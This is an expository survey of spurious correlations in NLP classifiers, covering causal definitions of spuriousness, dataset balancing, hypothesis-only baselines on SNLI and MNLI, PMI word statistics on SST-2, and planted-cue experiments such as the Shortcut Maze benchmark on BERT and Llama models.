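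They also tested whether models pick up these correlations. They gave fine-tuned models single-word inputs and compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ for each label to the 50 with the lowest. For a model trained on SNLI, a large inference dataset, the high-$z$ words raised the probability of their label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the low-$z$ words did. For a model trained on a dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was 2 points. This is evidence that models use the correlations, but the inputs were unrealistic, and the results don't show that the words cause errors in full sentences.

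### Eisenstein's toy grammar

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) examined the competency assumption with an invented language of restaurant reviews. Every sentence has a subject ("the pizza"), a linking verb ("is" or "isn't") and an adjective phrase ("delicious"). The subject determines the topic. The verb and adjective together determine the sentiment, so replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes it.

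The grammar picks the topic and the sentiment together, with these probabilities:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1+α)/4 | (1−α)/4 |
| Sushi | (1−α)/4 | (1+α)/4 |

The number α, between −1 and 1, measures how much the reviewers prefer pizza. Among sentences about pizza, the positive share is (1+α)/2. With α = 0.4, that share is 70%, the same as in the example of the 200 texts, so the z-statistic can't distinguish "pizza" from a word of praise. "Pizza" correlates with the label even though changing the word doesn't change the label. The same is true of "Spielberg" in film reviews.

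The grammar then expresses the sentiment with or without negation. A positive sentence has the form "is great" with probability β₊ and "isn't disappointing" otherwise. A negative sentence has the form "is disappointing" with probability β₋ and "isn't great" otherwise.

Suppose β₊ is 0.95 and β₋ is 0.8, and take 100 sentences of each sentiment. "Great" occurs in 95 positive sentences and 20 negative ones, so it is positive 83% of the time. "Isn't" occurs in 5 positive sentences and 20 negative ones, so it is negative 80% of the time. Both words correlate with the label, even though nobody discarded any data, because reviewers rarely use negation and use it more often in negative sentences. Eisenstein therefore objects that Gardner and colleagues attribute such correlations too narrowly to annotator bias and priming.

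If both probabilities are one half, "is great", "isn't disappointing", "is disappointing" and "isn't great" are equally common. Each verb and each adjective then appears in positive sentences half the time, so the competency assumption holds for all of them. Yet changing the verb or the adjective in any of these sentences flips its sentiment, so a word can have a causal effect on the label without being correlated with it.

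The assumption holds only in this perfectly balanced case, and a larger grammar has more settings that must balance. In real text, almost every word will correlate with the label to some degree. A statistical test can list those words, but picking out the dangerous ones requires knowledge of the task, for example that the sentiment of a film review should stay the same if the actors had other names. Eisenstein concludes that no useful definition of spuriousness is possible without such knowledge.

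The causal distinction also helps predict which links will break. People in another city could plausibly prefer sushi, which would reverse the sign of α, but reviewers are unlikely to use "amazing" as a criticism. A word's effect on the label can still vary in strength. Feder and colleagues point out that "boring" may be a stronger negative sign for a book than for a kitchen appliance, but they don't count this as a spurious correlation because the word directly affects the label in both cases.

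Eisenstein acknowledges that the toy grammar treats "isn't" and "great" the same way, since both affect the sentiment, although researchers worried about negation as a cue long before they worried about adjectives. He suggests that one might prefer each word to be informative about only a few labels across many tasks, but doesn't develop the idea.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate names from negation with two quantities borrowed from the study of causes. The probability of necessity (PN) starts from texts that contain a word and have label $y$, and asks how often the label would change if another fitting word replaced it. The probability of sufficiency (PS) starts from texts that lack the word and have a different label, and asks how often putting the word in would produce $y$:

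$$\mathrm{PN} = p\big(Y(X_i \neq x_i) \neq y \,\mid\, X_i = x_i,\; Y = y\big)$$

$$\mathrm{PS} = p\big(Y(X_i = x_i) = y \,\mid\, X_i \neq x_i,\; Y \neq y\big)$$

Here $Y(\cdot)$ is the label the text would have after the change, and both quantities average over the rest of the text.

"Spielberg's new film is brilliant" stays positive if we substitute another director's name, and adding Spielberg's name to a negative review doesn't make it positive. The name's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are therefore both close to zero, so it is irrelevant to the label. Names can occasionally matter, as in Joshi and colleagues' example "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", where the film title determines the sentiment. "Not" has high necessity because removing it often flips the label, but Joshi and colleagues give it low sufficiency because its effect depends on what it negates.

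Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a word as 1 − PS. Under a strict reading, nearly every word is somewhat spurious, as in the competency view, because some context can override almost any word's effect on the label. For example, "A terrific cast wasted on a dull script" is negative despite the word "terrific". They admit that the strict reading is probably too demanding, and they would treat words with high PS as harmless.

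The values also depend on the texts. In Eisenstein's grammar, changing "is" to "isn't" in a positive sentence always makes it negative, so the sufficiency of negation for the negative label is 1 and its spuriousness is 0. Sufficiency would be much lower for a long review with many clauses, and is probably somewhere in between for SST-2's short fragments.

Measuring either quantity requires people to label altered texts. Joshi and colleagues used a language model to replace the feature in randomly chosen inference examples, then labelled the results themselves. They estimated a necessity of 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for heavy word overlap between the two sentences, and 0 for punctuation. With only 20 examples, these estimates are rough, but the gap between 0.8 and 0 is too large for the small sample to explain.

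### Which remedy fits which word

If a word, such as a name, is irrelevant to the label, a model should ignore it. One can balance the training data so that the name appears equally often with both labels, or remove information about the name from the vectors the network computes. One can then test the change by swapping the name for another and checking whether the prediction stays the same.

All of this is harder to apply to negation. A model should change its prediction when "not" is removed, so a swap can't show whether it relies on "not" too much. A better test uses texts that all contain "not" but differ in label, such as "not good" and "not bad". But those texts also differ in other words, and a model may fail because of an unfamiliar construction rather than the negation.

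Joshi and colleagues compared the two kinds of feature in an inference dataset, using "!!" added to some examples as the irrelevant feature and word overlap as the needed one. They split the examples by each feature in turn, balanced the labels within each group, trained a RoBERTa model on one group and tested it on the other. Accuracy was about the same in both groups for "!!" but differed a lot for word overlap, even though overlap no longer predicted the label in training. Examples with high overlap tended to need knowledge of word meanings, while those with low overlap needed knowledge of the world.

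The researchers found a similar contrast when they removed the features from the network's vectors. Accuracy barely changed without the information about "!!" but dropped sharply without the information about word overlap. Balancing alone left word overlap as easy to extract from the vectors as before. Joshi and colleagues explain this with the phrase "not good", which a network can't represent properly without also representing "not". Finding a needed cue inside a model is therefore not evidence that the model uses a shortcut.

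The remedy for negation is therefore to train on more examples of the constructions a model gets wrong, such as double negatives, or to use a model that learned those constructions in pretraining. Joshi and colleagues are fairly pessimistic about doing better with training methods alone.

Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, offer a compromise for cues that matter somewhat. Their example is a rating such as "8/10" in the text of a film review. It misleads a classifier when the review is otherwise scathing, but it helps when the text is ambiguous. They estimate the feature's true average effect on the label, τ, and penalise the model when its own response differs:

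$$\lambda\,\big(f(X,1) - f(X,0) - \tau\big)^2$$

Here $f(X,1)$ and $f(X,0)$ are the predictions for the same text with and without the feature, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. τ should be about 0 for "Spielberg" and clearly positive for "terrific". A single average works badly for "not". In the balanced toy grammar, negation raises the sentiment of half the sentences and lowers that of the other half, so τ is 0 and the penalty would push a model to ignore the word.

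### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, state precisely what it means for a model to ignore something. Let $Z$ be a property that shouldn't affect the prediction, such as a film's genre, and let $X(z)$ be the text as it would have been if that property had the value $z$ and all else were the same. A classifier $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

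$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

For instance, changing "Adam Sandler" (a comedy actor) to "Hugh Grant" (a romance actor) shouldn't change a predicted star rating. This is a requirement on the model's prediction, whereas in Eisenstein's grammar the true label stays the same when the subject changes. If changing a name changes the prediction but not the true label, the model is using a shortcut.

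Nobody can observe both versions of a review, so Veitch and colleagues derived a condition that an invariant classifier's predictions must satisfy in ordinary data. The condition depends on how the labels arose. If a reviewer chooses a rating and then writes a text to explain it, the label causes the text, and the predictions must be independent of $Z$ among texts with the same label. If readers vote on whether a review is helpful, the text causes the label, and the predictions must be independent of $Z$ overall, provided the link between $Z$ and the label comes from a common cause. A penalty during training can push a model towards the condition that applies. The condition is necessary for invariance but not sufficient.

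They tested this on Amazon clothing reviews, planting a misspelled "the" that correlated with certain ratings. With the penalty that matched the way the labels arose, switching the spelling changed 1.4% of predictions. With the other penalty, the best result was 2.8%, and achieving it lowered accuracy. In another test, with real sentiment words, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to the words that were not supposed to affect its predictions.

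It isn't obvious which case SST-2 belongs to. The critic's verdict, which Pang and Lee used, presumably came before the text, but the treebank's judges rated existing text. The choice can greatly affect accuracy. Suppose 200 reviews mention Spielberg, 180 of them positive, in a collection where half of all other reviews are positive. A perfect classifier can satisfy independence among texts with the same label. To satisfy overall independence, a classifier would have to call only 100 of the Spielberg reviews positive, and so get at least 80 wrong. Veitch and colleagues list this as the main limitation of their method, which throws away too much when the rest of the text is also related to $Z$. That happens here because reviews of well-liked films naturally contain more praise.

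When the approach's assumptions hold and only the non-causal link between $Z$ and the label changes, the invariant classifier that was best on the training data is guaranteed to be the best invariant classifier on the new data. On data like the training set, where the shortcut works, it is usually somewhat less accurate than a classifier that uses the shortcut.

### The argument over balancing

If every single-word correlation is spurious, the natural response is to build datasets without any. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this removes either too little or too much. Their example of too little is a training set of four phrases:

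| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so the set meets the competency condition. A model can still memorise the word pairs, and it will then classify "not very good" as positive because "very good" was positive in training.

Balancing the pairs as well would prevent this, but "not good" would then have to be positive half the time, and a model could learn nothing about negation from the dataset. If dataset builders balanced every combination up to the length of the longest text, each text would have to appear with both labels, and no signal would remain. Nobody proposes going that far, and Gardner and colleagues ask only for balanced single words. But builders do have to stop balancing at some length, and nobody has a rule for choosing it.

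Schwartz and Stanovsky also think full balance would be undesirable even if it were possible. People fill gaps in what they read with default assumptions, for example that someone who gets a gift is happy. On this view "terrific" should mean praise until something in the context says otherwise. (They make an exception for social stereotypes, which they don't want models to use as defaults.)

However, balancing can preserve what a word means in context. In Eisenstein's balanced grammar, a model can no longer guess the label from "great" alone, but it can still learn that "is great" is positive and "isn't great" is negative.

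A model can be far too confident in such a guess. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a RoBERTa model trained on SST-2 the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." The surprise could have been pleasant or unpleasant, but the model called the sentence positive with 99.99% confidence. Three attribution methods each ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. Schwartz and Stanovsky present this single example only as proof that the problem exists. They would rather let models decline to answer in such cases, which SST-2's two labels don't allow.

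They do concede that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve performance on new data. In the most direct test, Serrano and colleagues reweighted the training examples in three datasets of sentence or question pairs, which brought the labels closer to an even split for thousands of words at once. But models trained on the reweighted data still did better on texts where a word had its usual label than on texts where it had an unusual one, though the gap shrank somewhat.

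One reason is that correlations between word pairs and labels grew stronger. In the example of the 200 texts with "terrific", balancing the labels means giving each of the 60 negative texts 2.3 times the weight of a positive one, which also adds weight to every phrase that happens to occur in those 60 texts. Reweighting can't add variety that the data lacks, so the result is stronger evidence against reweighting than against collecting new examples.

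Under strong independence assumptions, Gardner and colleagues prove that editing old examples to create new ones removes a word's correlation with the label if the edits change the label about half the time. Edits to film reviews from IMDb, another sentiment dataset, changed the label every time, and single words predicted the label in the edited texts about as well as in the originals. In a dataset of yes-or-no questions, for a typical word, 43% of edits changed the label, and almost all the detectable correlations disappeared.

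### Sentiment words, names and negation in SST-2

The theories agree about names and disagree about nearly everything else.

| View | "terrific" | "Spielberg" | "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competency problems | spurious | spurious | spurious |
| Causal effect on the label | not spurious | spurious | not spurious |
| Necessity and sufficiency | depends on how often context overrides it | irrelevant | needed but not sufficient |

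For "terrific", the disagreement is largely about what SST-2 is supposed to measure. Someone who wants to sort film reviews has no reason to remove the correlation, and GLUE's one-word rows are meant to teach it. The correlation should worry someone who treats the SST-2 score as evidence of language understanding, although Ravuru and Srivastava's finding that a BERT model trained on SST-2 didn't depend on any of five sentiment words is somewhat reassuring.

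Names are the clearest example of words whose link to a label should be corrected. Correcting these links can lower the score on an ordinary test set, as happened when Wang and Culotta deleted such words from their classifier.

A model may treat "not" as a sign of negative sentiment wherever it appears, and so misclassify "not a dull moment". Deleting "not" and seeing the prediction change wouldn't expose this mistake. A useful test set would need many positive sentences that contain "not".

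## Dataset statistics: how much surface cues alone predict

Researchers can look for spurious correlations in the data alone by counting how often each word occurs with each label, or by training a classifier on inputs that lack the information the task requires and measuring how far its accuracy exceeds chance. Both methods became common in natural language inference (NLI) in 2018. They are harder to apply to sentiment classification, because a review's words are most of the evidence a classifier is supposed to use.

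### Guessing the label from one sentence

In NLI, a classifier is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). For the datasets SNLI and MNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses for it, one for each label. A classifier that is given only the hypothesis has nothing to compare it with, so it should do little better than guess.

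Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained such a classifier with fastText, a simple program that counts words and pairs of neighbouring words. The classifier correctly labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI it reached 53.9%, compared with 35.4%.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on the hypotheses of ten datasets. It beat the most common label on six of them:

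| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | written by workers | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MNLI (development set) | written by workers | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | templates | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | school science questions | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | generated by programs | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| FN+ | automatic paraphrases | 61.1% | 57.5% |

The network improved most over always guessing the most common label on datasets where workers had written the hypotheses. Its accuracy was twice as high as that baseline on SNLI and more than 50% higher on MNLI, compared with about a third higher on SPR. On the other four datasets, it did no better than the baseline.

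A high score doesn't always mean the data is flawed. The network scored 86.6% on SPR, above the best published result of 80.6%. But SPR's hypotheses include sentences like "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", and readers can guess that the first is true and the second false. Poliak and colleagues consider this a different kind of bias because it reflects regularities of the real world.

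The cue in FN+, grammaticality, is harder to defend. The dataset's builders made hypotheses by replacing a word in the premise with an automatic paraphrase, and bad paraphrases produced sentences like "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues sampled 50 correct predictions for each label and found that 88% of the entailed hypotheses were grammatical, compared with 20% of the non-entailed ones, so a classifier could do fairly well by checking the grammar.

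Researchers still use hypothesis-only baselines. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) builds its baseline from ELECTRA, a pretrained network similar to BERT.

### The habits behind the cues

SNLI's premises are Flickr photo captions, and most describe people doing something. An easy way to contradict such a caption is to write that the person is asleep. Poliak and colleagues found that 88% of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping" were in contradictions, as were all 52 of "Nobody". Their ten words most predictive of contradiction also include "asleep", "sleeps", "alone", "no" and "empty".

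For entailment, where the hypothesis must be true, workers replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". For neutral, where it might be true, they added a detail ("tall", "sad") or a reason ("because"). Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions encouraged this. For a premise about two dogs running through a field, the sample hypotheses were "There are animals outdoors" (entailment) and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral).

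These habits also affected length. The median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens, while 60% of the entailed ones have 7 or fewer. Some workers apparently just deleted words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word also occurs in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A later test set, HANS, targets this kind of word overlap.

No single word accounts for much of the classifier's 67% accuracy. Each of the five words most strongly associated with contradiction in SNLI occurs in at most 3.2% of the contradictions, so the classifier must be combining many cues.

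Other ways of collecting data produce different cues. *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2018) converted questions about films, with right and wrong answers, into NLI pairs. In these pairs, negation words did not mark the examples without entailment, and length had little or no relation to the label. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) compared pairs from the usual writing task with pairs based on similar sentences or translations. The negation cue appeared again in the pairs from the writing task and was weaker in the others. That may be because the premises and hypotheses in the other pairs shared many words, but word overlap is itself a known cue.

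### Pointwise mutual information

To find such words, Gururangan and colleagues ranked them by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

Suppose a dataset has 30,000 hypotheses, 10,000 for each label, and 400 of them contain "sleeping". If the word were unrelated to the label, about 133 of the 400 would be contradictions. If 320 are contradictions instead, the word and the label occur together 2.4 times as often as expected, and the PMI is the natural logarithm of 2.4, or 0.88.

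A word that occurs once, in a contradiction, has a PMI of log 3, or 1.10. That is the highest possible value here, on the evidence of one sentence. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to the count of every word with every label. "Sleeping" would then have 420 contradictions out of 700:

| Word | Occurrences | In contradictions | PMI | PMI after adding 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sleeping" | 400 | 320 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
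| a word used once | 1 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.01 |
| "the" | 9,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |

The number 100 is arbitrary, and the z-statistic doesn't require one. But PMI works for any feature. Xiao, Fu and colleagues (2022) applied it to length in *DataLab*, an online tool for examining datasets, and found a PMI of 0.359 between entailment and SNLI's shortest hypotheses. If the logarithm is natural, about 48% of those hypotheses are entailments, which fits Gururangan and colleagues' finding that about half of the hypotheses with five tokens or fewer are entailments.

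### Word counts on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank

A sentiment example has no second sentence to hide. The nearest equivalent to a hypothesis-only test is to hide the word order, which Socher and colleagues did in 2013 when they compared their tree-based network, the RNTN, with simpler programs. These are the accuracies on the 1,821 positive and negative test sentences:

| Program | Input | Accuracy |
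|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (SVM) | word counts | 79.4% |
| Averaged word vectors | mean of the words' vectors | 80.1% |
| Naive Bayes | word counts | 81.8% |
| Bigram Naive Bayes | counts of words and word pairs | 83.1% |
| RNTN | words and parse tree | 85.4% |

Naive Bayes treats the words of a sentence as if they were independent of each other, given the label. It adds up one number per word,

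$$\log\frac{p(w\mid \text{positive})}{p(w\mid \text{negative})}$$

plus a constant for how common the two labels are. This number is the word's PMI with the positive label minus its PMI with the negative one, so Naive Bayes is in effect a classifier made of PMI scores. The SVM also gives each word a coefficient, but chooses the coefficients together so as to separate the two classes by as wide a margin as possible.

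Plain Naive Bayes classified about 1,490 test sentences correctly (81.8%), and the RNTN about 1,555. Most of the test sentences can therefore be classified from their words in any order. Some of the 1,490 will be correct by chance, but even if Naive Bayes classified some sentences reliably and guessed the rest at random, the reliable group would have to be about 64% of the test set to reach 81.8%.

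Models with similar overall scores can behave very differently on particular constructions. Socher and colleagues also negated 21 positive sentences. Bigram Naive Bayes changed its prediction correctly for 4 of them, and the RNTN for 15. On 131 test sentences in which "but" joins two parts with different sentiment, the RNTN labelled both parts and the combination correctly in 41% of cases, and bigram Naive Bayes in 27%. These constructions are too rare to affect the overall score much.

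In 2018, the larger BERT model scored 94.9%, 13 points above Naive Bayes, which means it classified about 240 more sentences correctly. Word order and pretraining probably each account for part of that difference.

In a review, a word like "dull" is reasonable evidence of sentiment by itself, so the high scores of the word-counting programs don't show that using words is a mistake. In NLI, by contrast, a score of 67% from the hypothesis alone is suspicious because the task is to compare two sentences. We also can't tell from the table how much "dull" contributes and how much "seagal" does, because Naive Bayes counts both.

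### Names, genres, length and punctuation

A more informative test for SST-2 would remove the sentiment words and measure how well names, genres, length and punctuation predict the label. No published study seems to have done this, or even systematically counted how often these features appear with each label.

Xiao and colleagues report more than ten potential artifacts in SNLI and SST-2 combined, but their main text gives figures only for SNLI and puts the rest in an appendix. A PMI list for SST-2 would in any case mix acceptable cues with spurious ones.

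Wang and Culotta tried to separate the two on Pang and Lee's older sentences, using the matched contexts from the Spielberg example. For each of the 366 words with the largest coefficients, they compared the label of every sentence $s$ containing the word with the label of its closest match $s^*$. With labels of 1 and −1, the word's estimated effect is the average difference:

$$\tau_w=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s\,\ni\,w}\big(y_s-y_{s^*}\big)$$

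In principle, "spielberg" should score near 0 and "refreshing" near 2. But good matches are often missing, and the estimates for the example words were very similar for spurious and genuine words. The closeness of the match was more useful than the estimates.

They therefore fed the estimate, the quality of the matches and several other measurements into a second classifier, trained on 200 to 300 words that people had labelled spurious or genuine. Given a random spurious word and a random genuine one, it ranked them correctly 66% to 82% of the time across four datasets, compared with 50% for guessing. This is useful for listing suspect words, but people had to judge which words are spurious.

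More is known about IMDb, a set of 50,000 full-length film reviews. Some reviews contain the reviewer's numerical rating, which *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) treats as a known artifact that models tend to use. Single sentiment words are surprisingly weak evidence of a review's label. *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns* (2022) selected about 6,000 IMDb reviews that contained adjectives from either a positive list ("great", "wonderful") or a negative list ("terrible", "awful"), but not both. The label matched the adjectives in only 67% of these reviews.

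Length probably explains some of this. IMDb reviews average 231 tokens, according to Ravuru and Srivastava, compared with 19 for the texts in SST-2. In a long review, the reviewer has room to call the soundtrack great and still judge the film to be bad.

### Task-specific information

Zhu, Balagopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the Task-Specific Information in Text-Based Classifications*, tried to put a number on what remains of a task once one subtracts its surface cues. They divide a text $X$ into a cue part $X_s$ and a task part $X_t$, which they assume to be independent. The task-specific information is then

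$$I(Y;X_t)=H(Y\mid X_s)-H(Y\mid X)$$

where $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty about the label $Y$ that remains after reading the text. Nobody can observe these uncertainties directly, so Zhu and colleagues estimate each one by a trained model's average loss on held-out data. For the first, they train a small network that knows only two numbers about each text, its share of punctuation marks and its share of common function words (leaving out negations). For the second, they fine-tune BERT and two similar networks on the full text and take the best.

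They measure information in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A task with two equally common labels has at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, and a task with three has at most 1.10:

| Dataset | Task | Task-specific information | Upper limit | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | inference | 0.68 | 1.10 | 62% |
| IMDb | film reviews | 0.43 | 0.69 | 62% |
| Yelp | customer reviews | 0.41 | 0.69 | 59% |
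| QQP | duplicate questions | 0.31 | 0.69 | 45% |

Zhu and colleagues emphasise that MNLI needs about 0.4 nats more than QQP, but MNLI also has a third label. Relative to its limit, MNLI is level with IMDb. Adding word overlap as a third cue lowers MNLI's figure to 0.64 and QQP's to 0.23, so overlap is more informative about the label in QQP.

The missing 38% for IMDb includes both what punctuation and function words explain and what the full network failed to predict. Suppose the small network has a loss of 0.65 and the full one a loss of 0.25, a difference of 0.40 nats. A better full network with a loss of 0.10 would raise the difference to 0.55 nats on the same data. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues recommend using the best model available.

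The assumption that cues and task are independent is also doubtful for film reviews. If a director's name usually occurs alongside praise, the name and the praise contain some of the same information about the label, and the subtraction counts all of it as coming from the name. Zhu and colleagues didn't test SST-2, and their two cues don't include names or genres, though the method could include them.

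*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) uses a related measure to find individual words that carry information about a label. In a collection of tweets labelled for hate speech, terms from African-American English predicted the label "offensive" even when the writer used them inoffensively. This is the same problem as with Spielberg's name, but it has worse consequences for people whose posts a filter removes.

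### From the data to a trained model

Gururangan and colleagues also divided the SNLI test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three networks trained on both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such networks rely heavily on the cues.

That conclusion is stronger than the result supports. Easy examples may be easy because the inference is sound, as it is from "dog" to "animal", and the researchers point out that such examples contain real inferences. A network that made the same predictions as the hypothesis-only classifier would also score zero on the hard examples, so this one must have learned a good deal from the premises.

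*Adversarial NLI* (2019), a dataset of examples that people wrote to fool existing models, shows how a hypothesis-only score can make a model look as if it ignores the premise. RoBERTa, trained on this dataset, scored about 86% on MNLI with both sentences and 52% with the hypothesis alone, so it did use premises. On the second of Adversarial NLI's three test sets, the same two versions scored 43.3% and 42.6%. These scores were close because the test set was too hard for the model even with the premise.

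Naive Bayes calculates its coefficients from word counts, so counting the words in the data is enough to show which ones it uses. BERT's predictions have no fixed relation to those counts, so the counts can't show whether BERT uses "seagal".

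## Experiments that plant a shortcut in the training data

Real data doesn't come with a list of the cues a model like BERT has learned to use, so researchers create a spurious correlation themselves. They insert a cue into training texts so that it correlates with a particular label, then fine-tune a model on the result. They compare the model's accuracy on an ordinary test set, where the cue and label are linked as in the training data, with its accuracy on an anti-test set, where the link is reversed. A model that ignores the cue should do equally well on both.

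A planted cue makes it easier to check all three claims about a shortcut. Researchers know that the cue correlates with the label because they arranged it. If the two test sets are otherwise alike, lower accuracy on the anti-test set shows both that the model uses the cue and that this causes errors. (Knowing the right answer also makes planted cues useful for grading attribution methods.)

Planted cues may differ from the cues in real text. An inserted word has no connection with the rest of the review, whereas Spielberg's name tends to appear alongside praise. Real correlations also rarely reverse completely. These experiments are therefore better for showing what shortcuts can do than for estimating how much harm they do in SST-2.

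### The Shortcut Maze benchmark

Many early experiments planted very obvious cues, such as a letter or punctuation mark at the end of a text. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, built a benchmark with subtler ones. It has seven kinds of cue in three classes:

| Class | Cue | Goes with higher labels | Goes with lower labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | single term | "honestly" | no "honestly" |
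| Occurrence | synonyms | one of 15 phrases like "frankly speaking" | none of them |
| Occurrence | category | "I wrote this review in" a country | the same, with a city |
| Style | register | formal language | casual language |
| Style | author | imitation of Shakespeare | imitation of Hemingway |
| Concept | occurrence | a comment on a beer's aroma | a comment on its appearance |
| Concept | correlation | praise for the aroma | criticism of the aroma |

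The experiments plant the occurrence and style cues in Yelp customer reviews, rated from 1 to 5, and in GoEmotions texts labelled neutral, amusement, joy or excitement. They plant the concept cues in beer reviews, where the model must predict the rating for palate (how the beer feels in the mouth). The language model Llama2-70b rewrote the texts for the style cues. One cue uses the names of countries and cities. The names in the test sets don't occur in training, so a model can't exploit this cue by memorising them.

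For the single-term cue, Zhou and colleagues first removed "honestly" from all the reviews. They then put it back at the start of a randomly chosen sentence, with a probability that depended on the rating:

| Yelp rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and ordinary test | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Anti-test | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |

All five ratings are equally common. Of the reviews that contain "honestly", 40% have five stars and none have one star, while 40% of the reviews without it have one star and none have five. A classifier based only on whether the word is present would score 40% on the ordinary test, twice the rate for guessing, and zero on the anti-test.

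A strength parameter, λ, multiplies the training probabilities. At λ = 0.6, 60% of the five-star training reviews contain "honestly". Lowering λ makes the word rarer and its absence less informative, since some five-star reviews lack it. The word's presence remains just as informative, because every probability shrinks by the same factor. The test sets use the full probabilities.

### BERT's results

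Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned BERT five times for each cue and averaged the results. At full strength (λ = 1), its accuracy was lower on every anti-test set:

| Cue | Yelp, ordinary | Yelp, anti-test | GoEmotions, ordinary | GoEmotions, anti-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 63.4% | 36.4% | 91.4% | 20.3% |
| Synonyms | 63.5% | 44.8% | 91.0% | 50.2% |
| Country or city | 65.0% | 38.1% | 91.5% | 33.7% |
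| Formal or casual | 60.8% | 41.5% | 89.1% | 30.2% |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway | 60.4% | 33.3% | 73.7% | 18.7% |

On Yelp, BERT's 36.4% is still far above the 0% that a classifier looking only for "honestly" would score, so BERT also used the rest of the review. The GoEmotions results are worse partly because "neutral" is probably the most common label, and every neutral text in the anti-test set contains "honestly", which no neutral text did in training. The same model scored 88.8% on the unmodified GoEmotions test texts, so an ordinary test would have shown almost no sign of the problem.

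The concept cues reduced accuracy less. Accuracy on beer reviews fell from 78.8% to 66.4% when the cue was the topic of the extra comment, and from 91.2% to 69.5% when the cue was the opinion of the aroma. In the second case, every training review paired a comment on the palate with a comment on the aroma that had the same rating. The labels were therefore consistent with judging either one, so it is a little unfair to call BERT's mistakes on the anti-test set a failure to learn the task.

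Weakening the cue greatly narrowed the gap between the two test sets. With "honestly" in Yelp, the gap fell from 27 points at λ = 1 to 8.5 at 0.8 and 2.8 at 0.6. In GoEmotions, it fell from 71 points to 31 and then 5.5. Even at 0.6, the Yelp training data contained no one-star review with "honestly", yet BERT still did fairly well on a test set in which every one-star review had it. This is somewhat reassuring about natural cues, which are rarely as consistent as the full-strength planted ones.

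To check that "honestly" itself caused the errors, Zhou and colleagues applied an attribution method called SHAP to 100 Yelp reviews. The word contributed an average of +1.58 to the five-star label, compared with about −0.01 for other words, and −0.85 to the one-star label. At λ = 0.8, its average contribution to the five-star label dropped to 0.53.

The results for style are harder to interpret, because rewriting a review can change its meaning. Zhou and colleagues admit that the labels of middling reviews may have shifted. If imitation Shakespeare makes a harsh review sound kinder, accuracy on the anti-test set would fall even for a model that ignored style. GPT-4 gave the Shakespeare versions of Yelp reviews a score of 4.12 out of 5 for preserving the original attitude, where 4 means "75% similar".

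### Llama models and robust training methods

Zhou and colleagues repeated the tests with three larger language models, Llama2-7b, Llama2-13b and Llama3-8b, which have roughly 60 to 120 times as many parameters as BERT. These are the falls in accuracy from the ordinary test to the anti-test, in percentage points:

| Cue | BERT | Llama2-7b | Llama2-13b | Llama3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly", GoEmotions | 71 | 49 | 21 | 35 |
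| Country or city, GoEmotions | 58 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Author's style, GoEmotions | 55 | 45 | 35 | 57 |
| Opinion of aroma, beer | 22 | 2 | 9 | 28 |

The Llama models almost completely ignored the difference between countries and cities, which had badly misled BERT. But Llama3-8b did slightly worse than BERT on author's style and on the opinion of the aroma. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a better model may be better at noticing subtle cues and therefore more likely to use them. That fits these two results, but a model that knows more about the world should also find it easier to tell countries from cities, and the Llama models barely used that cue.

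Differences between the Llama models are unreliable because the results varied widely between training runs. For Llama2-13b with "honestly" in GoEmotions, the standard deviation of the fall was about 25 points, larger than the average fall of 21. The comparison with BERT also doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the Llama models were fine-tuned with QLoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters, while BERT's fine-tuning changed the whole network.

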